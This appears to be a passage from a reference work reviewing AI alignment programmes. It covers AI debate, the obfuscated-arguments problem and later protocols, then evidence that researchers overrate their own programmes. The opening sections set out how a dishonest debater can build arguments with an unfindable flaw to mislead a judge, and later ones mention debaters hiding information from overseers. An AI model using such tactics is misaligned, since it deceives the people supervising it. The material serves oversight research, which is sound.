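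The judge also can't automatically side with the debater who doubts the argument, because an honest argument may look the same. Suppose all 100 steps are correct, and the dishonest debater insists that one is wrong but can't say which. The judge again sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and a random check finds no flaw. Barnes and Christiano knew of no reliable way to tell the two cases apart except by checking enough steps. To have a 90% chance of finding a single flaw among 100 steps, the judge has to check 90 of them.

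They also showed how to build such arguments on purpose. To defend a false claim *F*, pick a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and assert two things:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

If *A* is false, the first assertion is wrong. If *A* is true, the second is wrong, because *F* is false. Exactly one is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can defend each assertion with two more in a similar way. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

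In the physics debates, the dishonest debater picked a relevant claim and built an argument on it. The claim would probably be true if the debater's wrong answer were correct, and had about an even chance of being true otherwise. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this strategy worked for every physics question they had been studying.

### Why the theorem does not rule this out

The 2018 theorem assumes that the players have unlimited computing power. Bob could expose the false count of primes only because he knew the true count for every range. Suppose instead that each player can count exactly over at most 1,000 numbers at a time and has to estimate beyond that. They do know the true total for the first million numbers, and Alice overstates it by eight. At each split she gives counts for the two halves that fit the estimates well, so Bob has to guess which half is wrong. After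 ten splits he reaches one of about 1,000 short ranges. If eight of these contain an error, his guesses lead to one of them less than 1% of the time. Barnes and colleagues described a general version of this example in early 2020.

Researchers in the programme had partly anticipated the problem. Irving and colleagues had acknowledged in 2018 that their model left out limits on the players' computing power, and Irving and others had pointed out that perfect play might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that human debaters could often use ordinary language to create such situations in ways that were hard to tell from honest argument.

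They concluded from this that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computing, people can essentially trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out in full and check. People hardly need a debate for these, because the AI could write out the whole proof and a second program could check every step.

This rules out a lot in practice. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of something because of concepts and instincts built up over years. In a debate, the expert has to replace those reasons with a long chain of steps that a layperson can follow, and may be worse at finding mistakes in that chain than in the original reasoning.

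### Repairs considered in 2020

Banning long arguments that depend on every step would also ban many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest physics arguments for comparison. Each had around 30 claims before it was half complete, and judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

Requiring debaters to argue from their real reasons fails similarly, because an honest expert who relied on intuition also has to construct a different argument for the judge.

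A debater can sometimes show that an obfuscated argument is wrong without finding its flaw. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048, a huge number used as a challenge in cryptography, has no prime factor below some value and none above it. Finding the false half would require factoring the number, which is too hard. But the opponent can give a fairly short proof that the number is not prime, and explain that a mistake in this proof would be much easier to find than the factors. If the dishonest debater can't point to a mistake, there probably isn't one.

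There was no such easy comparison for the physics arguments. A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. But Barnes thought the honest debater might have only a feeling, from having solved many physics problems, that this approach makes things messy, and debate is bad at testing reasons like that.

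Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole arguments at the start and then quote from each other's. Barnes thought this was close to how people would run debates in practice, but it works only if the arguments are short enough to write down.

Judges could also accept only robust arguments, which stay valid unless many steps are wrong. If a 100-step argument fails only when at least 30 steps are wrong, checking ten steps at random gives a better than 97% chance of finding an error in a failed argument. This works for such arguments, but Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough.

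Christiano also proposed a way to handle knowledge that comes from experience instead of step-by-step reasoning. Barnes called it imitative generalisation. In her example, every husky in a set of training photographs stands on snow, so an ordinary network might learn that snow means "husky". Under the proposal, the AI would search for written instructions that help people label the photographs correctly and that seem reasonable to them in advance. People would reject the rule about snow and accept one about grey, fluffy, wolf-like dogs. Debaters could then rely on the instructions without going through all the data each time. But Barnes said in 2021 that they had no version that seemed likely to work, because nobody knew how to write instructions that were both understandable to people and about as easy to train as a large neural network.

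### Strength of the evidence

Unusually, the programme's own researchers found and published the obfuscated arguments problem. In early 2020 they had said that a negative result would ideally be a clear reason why debate could not work for some class of questions, or at least a question and a dishonest strategy that reliably won. Irving also commented on drafts of the December update.

Debate was also easier to test than the other programmes because two experts and a layperson could play the game years before any AI could. MIRI had no comparable way to test a theory of ideal reasoning, and ARC had to look for faults in its early ELK proposals on paper.

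The experiments provided only modest evidence that the dishonest strategy works. Barnes said the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that it does. They had constructed some of these arguments and judged informally that someone with practice could become good at it, but had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. The logical construction is stronger evidence that the problem exists in principle, though it doesn't show how often an AI in training would learn to exploit it. Barnes had stopped working on debate by April 2021, and she thought the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".

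## How confidence in debate changed after 2020

Nobody who worked on debate seems to have given a numerical probability that it would work, so the only evidence of changes in their confidence is their qualitative statements. Some of these are about the 2018 protocol, in which the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single point that a person can judge. Others are about the broader idea that AIs arguing against each other can help people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

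### The first doubts

In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano gave up the hope that debate could verify anything for which a human-understandable argument exists, even an argument far too long for anyone to go through. They now thought people could trust only small or robust arguments. "Small" was relative to the computing used in training, so debate could still help with arguments too long for an unaided person. The problem was not specific to the rules of debate, because they saw the same limit in amplification, a related method in which a person splits a task among AI assistants and a new AI learns to imitate the whole team.

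Barnes was more doubtful about the general idea when she spoke to AXRP in April 2021. She thought people would need "another piece" besides debate to learn everything a model knows. But she said debate had attracted her because, if human judges don't favour the truth even slightly when two equally matched AIs argue, other methods of supervision are probably in trouble too. She thought the problems people raise first, such as how dismal political debates are, were relatively easy to fix.

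Christiano changed research topics when he left OpenAI to start ARC. Neither he nor OpenAI seems to have published a statement about debate's prospects since then.

Dario Amodei, the 2018 paper's third author, now runs Anthropic. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that he and Amodei had already disagreed in 2018 or 2019 about a related question, whether a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew more capable. Amodei expected that it would, while Irving distrusted that kind of generalisation. Someone who shares Amodei's expectation has less need for debate, whatever they think of its chances. But in an undated talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman called debate between AIs with a human moderator his team's main agenda for getting answers that people can rely on without deferring to the model. He was describing a priority,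 which is weaker evidence of confidence than a forecast.

### Writing out every step

Irving kept working on the theory, first at Google DeepMind and later at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In 2023 he, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*. It avoids obfuscated arguments by no longer letting the debaters narrow the debate to a part of an argument that nobody has written out.

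Alice, the first debater, writes out her complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A dishonest Alice can't hide a flaw in a part she hasn't written yet. An honest Bob can always win, and he needs only modest computing because each step is easy to check.

This saves a great deal of human effort. If the argument has a million steps, a person judges only one, but the debaters still have to write and read them all. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI that writes software. Under the 2018 protocol it would defend only the function its opponent attacks, but now it has to explain every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

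Barnes and Christiano had already said in 2020 that debate could handle arguments short enough to write out. The new protocol reduced the judge's work in such debates and gave them a firm theoretical basis. It did not extend debate to the longer arguments that Barnes and Christiano had lost hope of handling.

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post, Brown-Cohen explained why obfuscated arguments matter. An AI may reach an answer by a short computation that uses its own concepts, while the version a person could judge is much too long to write down. The debaters could use the short version as a guide and explore only one path through the long one. But this requires them to break the problem into parts again, and the natural ways of doing so bring back the obfuscated arguments.

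### Putting probabilities on the parts

In June 2025 the same three researchers published *prover-estimator debate*, which brings back the search through the parts but gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely the parts are to be true. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely each possible answer is.
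2. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
4. She splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

Alice gains points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and Bob loses the same number. In the early rounds, his error is the difference between the probability he gave a claim and the probability implied by his estimates for its parts. In the last round, it is the difference between his probability and the human judgment.

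In the old protocol, an honest debater faced with a false 100-step argument had to find the bad step. Now Bob can say that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is 99% likely to be sound. These numbers are consistent with each other, and it is up to Alice to find a fault in them. Suppose she picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low. If the step is sound, she gains 0.01, and if it is the bad one, she loses 0.99. Her average gain is

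0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

A dishonest debater who doesn't know where her own argument fails therefore gains no advantage from not knowing. This improves on the 2018 protocol, under which she would usually have won.

The theorem extends this to every strategy Alice might use. For each one, there is a Bob who doesn't need too much more computing than she does and whose probabilities she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. In the proof, Bob starts with equal probabilities and corrects them each time Alice could exploit a mistake. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the right answers. The theorem therefore shows that a good Bob exists but leaves open whether training would find him.

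Bob also has to be able to use Alice's abilities, which is realistic if the two are copies of one model but much less so if Alice is a stronger system. The guarantee is also only about averages, so the scores should push Alice towards correct answers over many questions, but the judge may still get any particular debate wrong.

### What the stability assumption excludes

An honest Alice does less well under the protocol. Suppose all 100 steps are correct, and a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities as before. Alice can pick any step, say that 99% is too low and be certain of winning, but she wins only 0.01 because Bob was just one percentage point off on each step, even though he was completely wrong about the conclusion.

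To rule out cases like this, the theorem assumes that Alice's argument is *stable*. Suppose that each part of the argument could be wrong with a probability of at most ε, however the errors are linked. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

A small ρ is good. In the 100-step argument, each step can have a 1% chance of being wrong while exactly one step is wrong every time. The conclusion then always fails, so ρ must be at least 100.

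The theorem technically covers a chain of this kind if ρ is large enough, but debate then no longer saves any work. The trainers would need roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal from an argument with *d* rounds of splitting. For a single round with ρ = 100, that is about 100 debates, no better than checking steps at random.

Splitting the chain into halves instead doesn't help, as the first row of this table shows. The table compares three ways of splitting a true claim, assuming every part is true and Alice splits the same way for seven rounds. The figures are this reference's own calculations and ignore constant factors.

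| How Alice splits each claim | ρ | Smallest claims after seven rounds | Debates needed for a useful signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, both needed | 2 | 128 | about 128 |
| Three steps, all needed | 3 | 2,187 | about 2,187 |
| Three pieces of evidence, any two of them enough | 1.5 | 2,187 | about 17 |

The second and third arguments are the same size, but the third needs less than a hundredth as many debates. Prover-estimator debate therefore needs far fewer debates for arguments that rest on overlapping evidence. The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of them did, a quarter of those positive findings would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

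The number of parts in each split also has to stay small. The proof's limit on Bob's computing contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of parts, so each extra part multiplies this factor by eight. With ten parts, the factor is about a billion.

To err on the side of safety, the protocol makes Alice lose if her argument is unstable. This prevents a dishonest Alice from winning with such an argument, but an honest Alice also loses if her only good argument is unstable, even when both debaters know she is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests handling mathematical subclaims separately, with computer-checkable proofs, and using debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This is sensible, but it works only if the claims that matter for safety fit clearly into one group or the other, and nobody knows whether they do.

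The honest arguments about the 2020 physics questions were long and fragile, even though the questions were hardly pure mathematics, which suggests that many questions lack stable honest arguments. When the new protocol appeared, Barnes was impressed by the formal work but did not think it solved the examples from 2020 or should much change anyone's view of the problem. She had never doubted that a judge could be safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it was hard to also accept the honest arguments that look the same. She acknowledged that her debaters might have made more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

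The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three other computer scientists, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error and are now co-authors. The corrected version, from July 2026, reaches the same general conclusion. Its title still refers to "avoiding" obfuscation, but its abstract uses the weaker word "mitigate".

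### Experiments with AI debaters

Experiments since 2020 have mostly used language models as debaters and often as judges too. The best-known early ones, including those of Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, let the debaters read a passage that the judge could not see. In these experiments, debate could beat *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer without an opponent, because the debaters brought out evidence from the passage. Zachary Kenton and colleagues then had weak models judge stronger ones in mathematics, coding, logic and questions that include images, and found smaller gains from debate, according to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

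The experiments with hidden passages have the same weakness as the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. An honest debater who can point to the relevant sentence can easily find the flaw in a lie. Kenton's tasks come closer to the real problem because the judge lacks ability as well as information, but debate helped less on them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) reports a favourable result from testing whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal of which answers are correct than consultancy or the answer alone does. Training would need a similar signal. The result is useful evidence that debate could improve rewards in training, but the tasks come from subjects where people can verify the answers, and debate is meant for subjects where nobody can.

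A larger study from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is less encouraging about AI judges. In five experiments with a total of 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, people improved their judgments after a debate but weaker AI models did not. The study controlled for the possibility that judges already knew the answer, which could make debate look more helpful than it is. It also tested several ways of using more than one judge per debate, because groups often judge better than individuals.

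The results for AI judges may be compatible, because a debate can be a better guide than a lone consultant even if it doesn't lead a judge to correct an earlier mistake. Still, the October result matters for the original plan, because Barnes had expected trainers to train a model to imitate human judges so that people would not have to judge every debate. If weaker models don't respond to debates as people do, the trainers will need to check carefully that the model imitates human judges faithfully.

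No published experiment seems to test directly whether AI debaters can win with obfuscated arguments. In 2025 a researcher at AISI said that the follow-up studies had too little statistical power to detect the problem, and that the team hoped to build datasets to test for it. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and measuring whether they get the right answer very reliably rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a significant margin. By that standard, a result like the 90% her team aimed for in 2019 would be more informative than most published comparisons.

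The models may not yet be good enough for such a test. Irving said in June 2026 that they could debate for only a couple of turns before their accuracy collapsed, while people can debate for hours. Obfuscated arguments depend on length, so they may not appear in such short debates.

### The 2025 safety case

AISI made the most careful attempt to say what debate would achieve if it worked. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), with Irving as one of its four authors, outlined a *safety case* for an AI trained by debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it must state the assumptions it depends on.

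The sketch has two parts. The first is meant to show that training rewards the right behaviour, which researchers call *outer alignment*. The second is meant to show that the trained model behaves that way in use, which they call *inner alignment*. In its summary, UK AISI lists what each part needs besides debate itself.

| Condition | Needed for | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration guarantees | Outer alignment | The AI tries out good behaviour often enough for training to reward it |
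| A solution to obfuscated arguments | Outer alignment | A liar cannot win with a flaw that neither debater can find |
| Good human input | Outer alignment | People give reliable answers to the simple questions at the end of a debate |
| Online training | Inner alignment | Training continues while people use the AI |
| A low-stakes setting | Inner alignment | No single mistake is a disaster |

The institute called debate a promising method for solving part of the alignment problem, and it used the gaps in the sketch to set one of its research agendas. Jacob Pfau, one of the authors, called existing methods "inadequate for scalable oversight, even ignoring deceptive alignment" in his April 2025 talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods, including debate, that are meant to keep supervision reliable as AI systems become more capable than their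 supervisors.

Nobody outside the institute seems to have published a detailed critique of the sketch. The main objection is that one of its own stated conditions is a solution to the problem that had stopped Barnes and Christiano. Prover-estimator debate, published a month later, solves that problem only for stable arguments.

The condition about human input is also hard to meet. One reader of the prover-estimator work asked what happens if people always find cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so she can pick those where people err in her favour. Bob then has to disagree with the judge or contradict his own earlier probabilities, and either loses him points. Brown-Cohen, Irving and their co-authors would like future protocols to reduce systematic human error. They also worry that debaters could hide information in the subclaims,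 and they say that the full safety case "has a lot more holes to fill".

The low-stakes condition limits the conclusion more than the others do. It allows for occasional mistakes that further training can correct, such as those of a research assistant whose work people can redo. It does not cover an AI that could do irreversible damage with one bad action, and fear of such an action was a major reason for wanting debate.

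### A narrower hope

In June 2026, about a year after the prover-estimator paper first appeared, Irving told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He thought there was a good chance that any method of scalable oversight would run into obfuscated arguments once AI systems became too capable for people to supervise reliably, unless somebody found a protocol that avoided them. He also said that nobody could yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that scalable oversight would work.

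He had not given up on the general idea. His best guess was that a combination of scalable oversight, a better theory of how models learn, and work on the personalities that models acquire in training would succeed. But Resolution, the non-profit he co-founded, treats scalable oversight as one of several approaches, alongside fields such as agent foundations and philosophy. He left AISI for family reasons, so his new job is not evidence of lost confidence. His decision to pursue several approaches is better evidence, since he explained that he did so because nobody knows what will work.

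Confidence in the 2018 protocol has not recovered. Irving said in 2026 that he had not fully understood obfuscated arguments until a couple of years earlier, although he had commented on drafts of the 2020 post that described them. Confidence in the general idea recovered somewhat, at least enough for a government institute to build a research agenda on it. The theoretical work is a fair reason for this, because it showed that lying can be made a losing strategy even when nobody can find the flaw in the lie. That was far from obvious in 2020. Achieving it meant giving up many of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano had wanted to keep.

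The field as a whole is probably also less confident in debate than the later papers suggest, because researchers who doubt a method rarely keep publishing about it. Barnes and Christiano moved to other work after 2020, and most of the papers since then come from people who stayed with debate or took it up later.

Irving thought the AI companies had mostly set the problem aside. He said they all relied on some version of scalable oversight, usually with models helping to supervise other models, and improved it by trial and error. He thought they were not addressing the known obstacles, partly because those obstacles do not yet appear at the current scale.

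## The case that proponents overrate their own programmes

In several of these programmes, leading proponents eventually became less hopeful. MIRI's leaders said their largest project had mostly failed, Barnes and Christiano called their earlier hope for debate overly optimistic, and Dalrymple came to doubt that the science behind provable safety would arrive in time. One explanation is that people tend to overrate a programme they have chosen, raised money for and spent years on. The strongest version of this explanation is that the ordinary ways people come to work on long shots leave each programme with members who overestimate its chances, even if none of them is lying or has unusually bad judgment. On this view, outsiders should lower the members' estimates before looking at the technical arguments.

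The downward revisions are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem. If four independent programmes each had a 25% chance of success, all four would fail about 32% of the time, even if every proponent had estimated the odds correctly. At 50% each, all four would fail only about 6% of the time. A few disappointments therefore can't show that proponents were overconfident unless those proponents had stated high odds, and most stated none. Better evidence comes from fields where researchers have made many checkable forecasts.

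### Forecasts in ordinary research

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. Shortly after the deadline, authors estimated the probability that each of their papers would be accepted. The survey told them that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions in the previous four years. The 9,907 responses covered 6,278 of the 9,034 papers submitted.

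The median forecast was a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted 25.8% of papers. More than 5% of responses gave a paper a 100% chance. Forecasts of up to 35% were about right on average, but higher forecasts were unrelated to acceptance, so papers given a 90% chance were accepted no more often than papers given 50%.

On a yes-or-no question, someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. Authors the conference had invited to oversee its reviewing did worse, scoring 0.33, even though they presumably knew the process well.

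The authors also ranked their own papers by scientific contribution. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time, about as often as authors' rankings disagreed with the conference's decisions (34%).

Only about 27% of those eligible responded, and some may have exaggerated in case a reviewer saw their answers. The survey also measured how authors expected reviewers to react, and an author can misjudge that while judging the paper correctly.

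Clinical trials are a closer comparison because they test whether a project succeeds. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the leaders of newly registered trials how likely their own trial was to reach certain goals (*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, 2022).

| Goal | Average forecast | How often it happened | Trials with a known result |
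|---|---|---|---|
| A statistically significant main result in favour of the treatment | 59.6% | 43.3% | 104 |
| Recruiting the planned number of patients | 78.8% | 42.7% | 281 |
| Finishing by the planned date | 72.2% | 13.4% | 536 |

The trial leaders were moderately too optimistic about the treatment and far too optimistic about the schedule. Their Brier score for the main result was 0.25, no better than always forecasting 50%. They could partly tell good prospects from bad ones, since a successful trial had received a higher forecast than an unsuccessful one about three times in four. Only 17% of the leaders Benjamin and colleagues approached took part.

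The result about schedules is especially relevant to AI safety, because a method is of little use if it arrives after the systems it was meant for. Any estimate of a programme's chance of succeeding in time therefore depends partly on a schedule forecast, the kind of forecast that the trial leaders were worst at.

Students make the same mistake with shorter projects. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students when they would submit a nearly finished thesis. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5. Even their worst-case estimates averaged only 48.6 days. In later experiments, people forecast mostly by imagining how the work would go and paid little attention to how long similar work had taken them. Working in a group doesn't seem to help, since *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005)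 describes research in which groups of business students were even more optimistic than individuals.

Yudkowsky's remedy in *Planning Fallacy* is to ask an experienced outsider how long similar projects have taken. But he recommends this for work that resembles past projects, and nobody has a record of past attempts to align superhuman AI.

Benjamin and colleagues cite an earlier study of neurology trials that counts against singling out proponents. It found that researchers working on the trials were no more optimistic about the treatments than independent experts were. A whole field can share the same optimism, in which case outside reviewers from that field won't correct it.

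### How selection produces overconfidence

Suppose a programme has a true 5% chance of success and 100 researchers examine it. Their estimates are honest but err in both directions, and each researcher joins only if their estimate is above 15%. The made-up numbers below show a possible result.

| Estimated chance of success | Researchers | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | Stay out |
| 5% | 30 | Stay out |
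| 8% | 10 | Stay out |
| 20% | 8 | Join |
| 30% | 2 | Join |

The average of all 100 estimates is 5%, so the researchers as a whole are unbiased. The ten who join give an average estimate of 22%, more than four times the true figure. None of them has exaggerated, and when they compare estimates they find that all their colleagues are hopeful too.

Much the same happens when one person chooses among several programmes. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that someone who picks the action that seems most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than to have underestimated them. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option will be worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one of their examples, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their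 value have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten such options, it would average about 1.5, so a researcher who considers more programmes before choosing one should expect a larger disappointment.

The size of the effect depends on why people join. If success were valuable enough for people to join at any estimate above 3%, 50 of the 100 researchers would join, and their average estimate would be 9% instead of 22%. The effect also depends on how much of the disagreement is error. In the example, all of it is, because there is only one true chance of success. Real members, however, may have joined because they understood something the others had missed.

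### Funding, reputation and years of work

Proponents also have reasons to sound confident. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) counted promotional words such as "revolutionary" in more than 11,000 applications to two funders of medical research. At one of them, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the estimated chance of funding rose from 14% for the least promotional applications to 22% for the most promotional, after allowing for differences such as the applicants' earlier success.

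This doesn't show that the wording won the funding, because applicants may use stronger words for better ideas. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* that proposals with more promotional language also scored higher on estimated innovativeness.

Research on school programmes provides more direct evidence that a stake in the result affects the findings. Wolf and her colleagues analysed about 170 studies of reading and mathematics teaching, according to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*. Studies carried out or paid for by a programme's developers reported substantially larger benefits than independent studies did. According to the published abstract, in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), this gap did not arise simply because the developers' programmes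 were more effective.

MIRI probably had less reason than most applicants to claim high odds of success. When Open Philanthropy increased its support in 2017, it was still sceptical of MIRI's research but thought it might prove extremely valuable. A funder like that mainly rewards a convincing case that success would matter a great deal, so applicants have more reason to overstate the relevance of their work than its chance of success.

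Concern for their reputation may affect when researchers admit doubts. In a survey of 316 researchers for *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, but only 17% of these cases were public. Among those who had kept quiet, 24% worried about how the admission would look, while 68% said they did not feel sure enough to make it. The sample was not representative, but proponents may keep sounding hopeful in public for some time after they begin to doubt their programmes.

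The evidence about years already invested is weaker. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, asked 821 people to choose between two options. When the options were projects, people were more likely to stay with one if they were asked to imagine they had already spent time on it. But the choices were hypothetical, and someone can persist with a project without overrating its chances. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* reports evidence about judgment from the workplace, where people give overly favourable assessments of employees they hired themselves.

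Proponents of two of the AI programmes changed course despite years of work. MIRI gave up its largest project after about three years, and ARC had a new approach to ELK within a year of publishing its report.

### Low odds and early admissions

One objection is that people who work on long shots often admit it. Christiano, for example, considers ARC's work worthwhile at about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Someone who thinks this way doesn't need high odds to join, so selection should inflate Christiano's estimate less. The NeurIPS survey also slightly supports trusting modest forecasts, since those up to 35% were about right. But these were close to the conference's usual acceptance rate, and nobody knows the usual success rate of alignment programmes.

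A low estimate can still be much too high. If ARC's true chance of success were 1%, an estimate of 10% would be ten times too high, a much larger error than the NeurIPS authors' nearly threefold overestimate. A funder who accepted that estimate would overestimate the expected value of the work by the same factor.

MIRI's forecast of a cool reception suggests that proponents can see how others view their work, but it is little evidence of whether they overrate it. The debate researchers gave better evidence of good judgment when they published their method's main flaw, since this lowered their own assessment of the programme. But they did so after running experiments in which the method could fail, and proponents of a mostly theoretical programme may wait much longer for such a correction.

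### Critics are selected too

The made-up table also applies to critics. Suppose only researchers who gave the programme a 1% chance feel strongly enough to write against it. Readers would then find members who say 22% on average and critics who say 1%. The 30 people who correctly say 5% neither join nor write, so their opinion is missing from the published debate. The critics are too pessimistic by a factor of five, which is about as large an error as the members' overestimate.

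Many people who find an argument unpersuasive stop reading before the end. Suppose the case for a programme has ten steps, and each step convinces 80% of the readers who reach it. Only about 11% of readers will accept the whole case. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* points out that when doubters drop out at different steps, the remaining believers can feel secure whether or not the conclusion is true. These believers see no single step that most people reject, and they can dismiss those who left as not having engaged with the whole case.

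Critics may also favour an approach of their own. Psychotherapy researchers call this allegiance, a tendency to believe in one's own methods at the cost of objectivity. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* describes an earlier analysis of non-directive supportive therapy for depression, in which a therapist listens and offers support without steering the conversation. Once the researchers allowed for allegiance, this therapy was as effective as the other therapies. A reviewer who expects safety to come from research on deep learning may likewise underrate a mathematical programme without intending to.

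Outsiders can be wrong even when they have no rival method to defend, so a sceptic's estimate isn't automatically neutral. Buehler and colleagues found that observers overestimated how long other people would take to finish a task.

Open Philanthropy partly avoided the problem of self-selected critics in its 2016 review by approaching reviewers who had not already decided to write about MIRI. Their lack of enthusiasm is therefore more informative than a similar number of unsolicited essays would have been. The four advisers were more likely to have allegiances, since at least some of them had their own research approaches.

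### Which self-estimates to discount

The evidence most clearly supports lowering proponents' estimates of how likely their programmes are to succeed, especially by a deadline. Trial leaders overestimated both their results and their speed, and selection would push up members' estimates even if nobody had an incentive to exaggerate.

How far to discount a proponent's estimate depends on the average estimate across programmes and on how much of the variation between estimates is error rather than real differences in prospects. Suppose the average is 5% and half of the variation is error. The best guess for a programme that its proponent puts at 20% would then be 12.5%, halfway between the two. For AI safety, nobody knows either the average or the share of error. The most useful extra information would come from people who studied a programme closely and decided not to join it, as Dewey did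 when he arrived at his 10% for MIRI's work.

Estimates of *relevance* should also be adjusted downward, though the evidence is less direct because none of these studies asked researchers how useful their work would be if it succeeded. People choose a programme partly because they think it matters, so selection should inflate these estimates in the same way. Incentives probably affect them more than they affect estimates of success probability, since a small chance of something very important can be enough to win a grant. They are also harder to correct, because an unsuccessful programme may never get far enough for anyone to learn whether its results would have helped.

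The NeurIPS authors were badly wrong about how others would react to their work, so such forecasts are not reliable in general. MIRI did not make the same mistake, perhaps because Soares had already seen how conference reviewers responded to similar work. There is no reason to adjust his forecast for optimism. However, its accuracy does not make MIRI's other estimates more trustworthy, because MIRI had no comparable feedback on whether its research would make AI safe.

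## The case that reviewers lacked the context to judge

A reviewer may also be unimpressed because they did not know enough to see what the work was for. Nate Soares argued this on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2016, in an exchange with Gregory Lewis, the critic who later lost the bet about Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI.

### Soares and Lewis

Lewis worried less about the doubtful relevance of MIRI's research than about its unimpressive results, because he thought it healthy for people to try different approaches to such an obscure problem. But the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student seemed harsh to him, since the reviewers had seen only a selection of papers.

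Soares replied that the papers were poor evidence of what MIRI could do. MIRI had sent *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* mainly to show that the simplest methods behind them could not be combined. He agreed that both were technically easy, and said the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week. He thought the impressive step came earlier, when Scott Garrabrant, the papers' main author, started from AIXI's failure to reason about itself, worked out that it might lack either of the two abilities the papers describe, and noticed that the obvious way to get one ruled out the other. A reviewer who starts from the finished definitions sees only the easy remaining part. Soares still thought it reasonable to measure that part, because it is hard to judge afterwards how difficult an idea was to have.

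He also thought that he and Open Philanthropy had misunderstood each other about the review. He had meant his low forecasts as a warning that these papers were weak evidence about MIRI's output, whoever read them. He believed Open Philanthropy had thought he was discounting only the external reviews. It gave significant weight to the advisers' reviews of the same papers.

Soares was not surprised that most of the advisers had missed MIRI's reasons, because MIRI had hardly discussed those reasons with anyone but Paul Christiano. But he had assumed that Daniel Dewey understood him, since Dewey had done alignment research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had worked with MIRI before. When Dewey wrote up his understanding midway through the process, Soares found many places where it was very different from what he had meant to convey. Soares blamed himself for not asking Dewey to explain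 things back to him. He also blamed himself for letting their early talks centre on which specific failure an AI would show if its designers did not understand logical uncertainty, although MIRI did not choose most of its problems that way.

Soares said the gap was so wide because MIRI had been thinking about these problems for over a decade and had ruled out many obvious paths. He added that understanding the existing alignment research took the equivalent of several university courses, and that nobody had written the textbooks.

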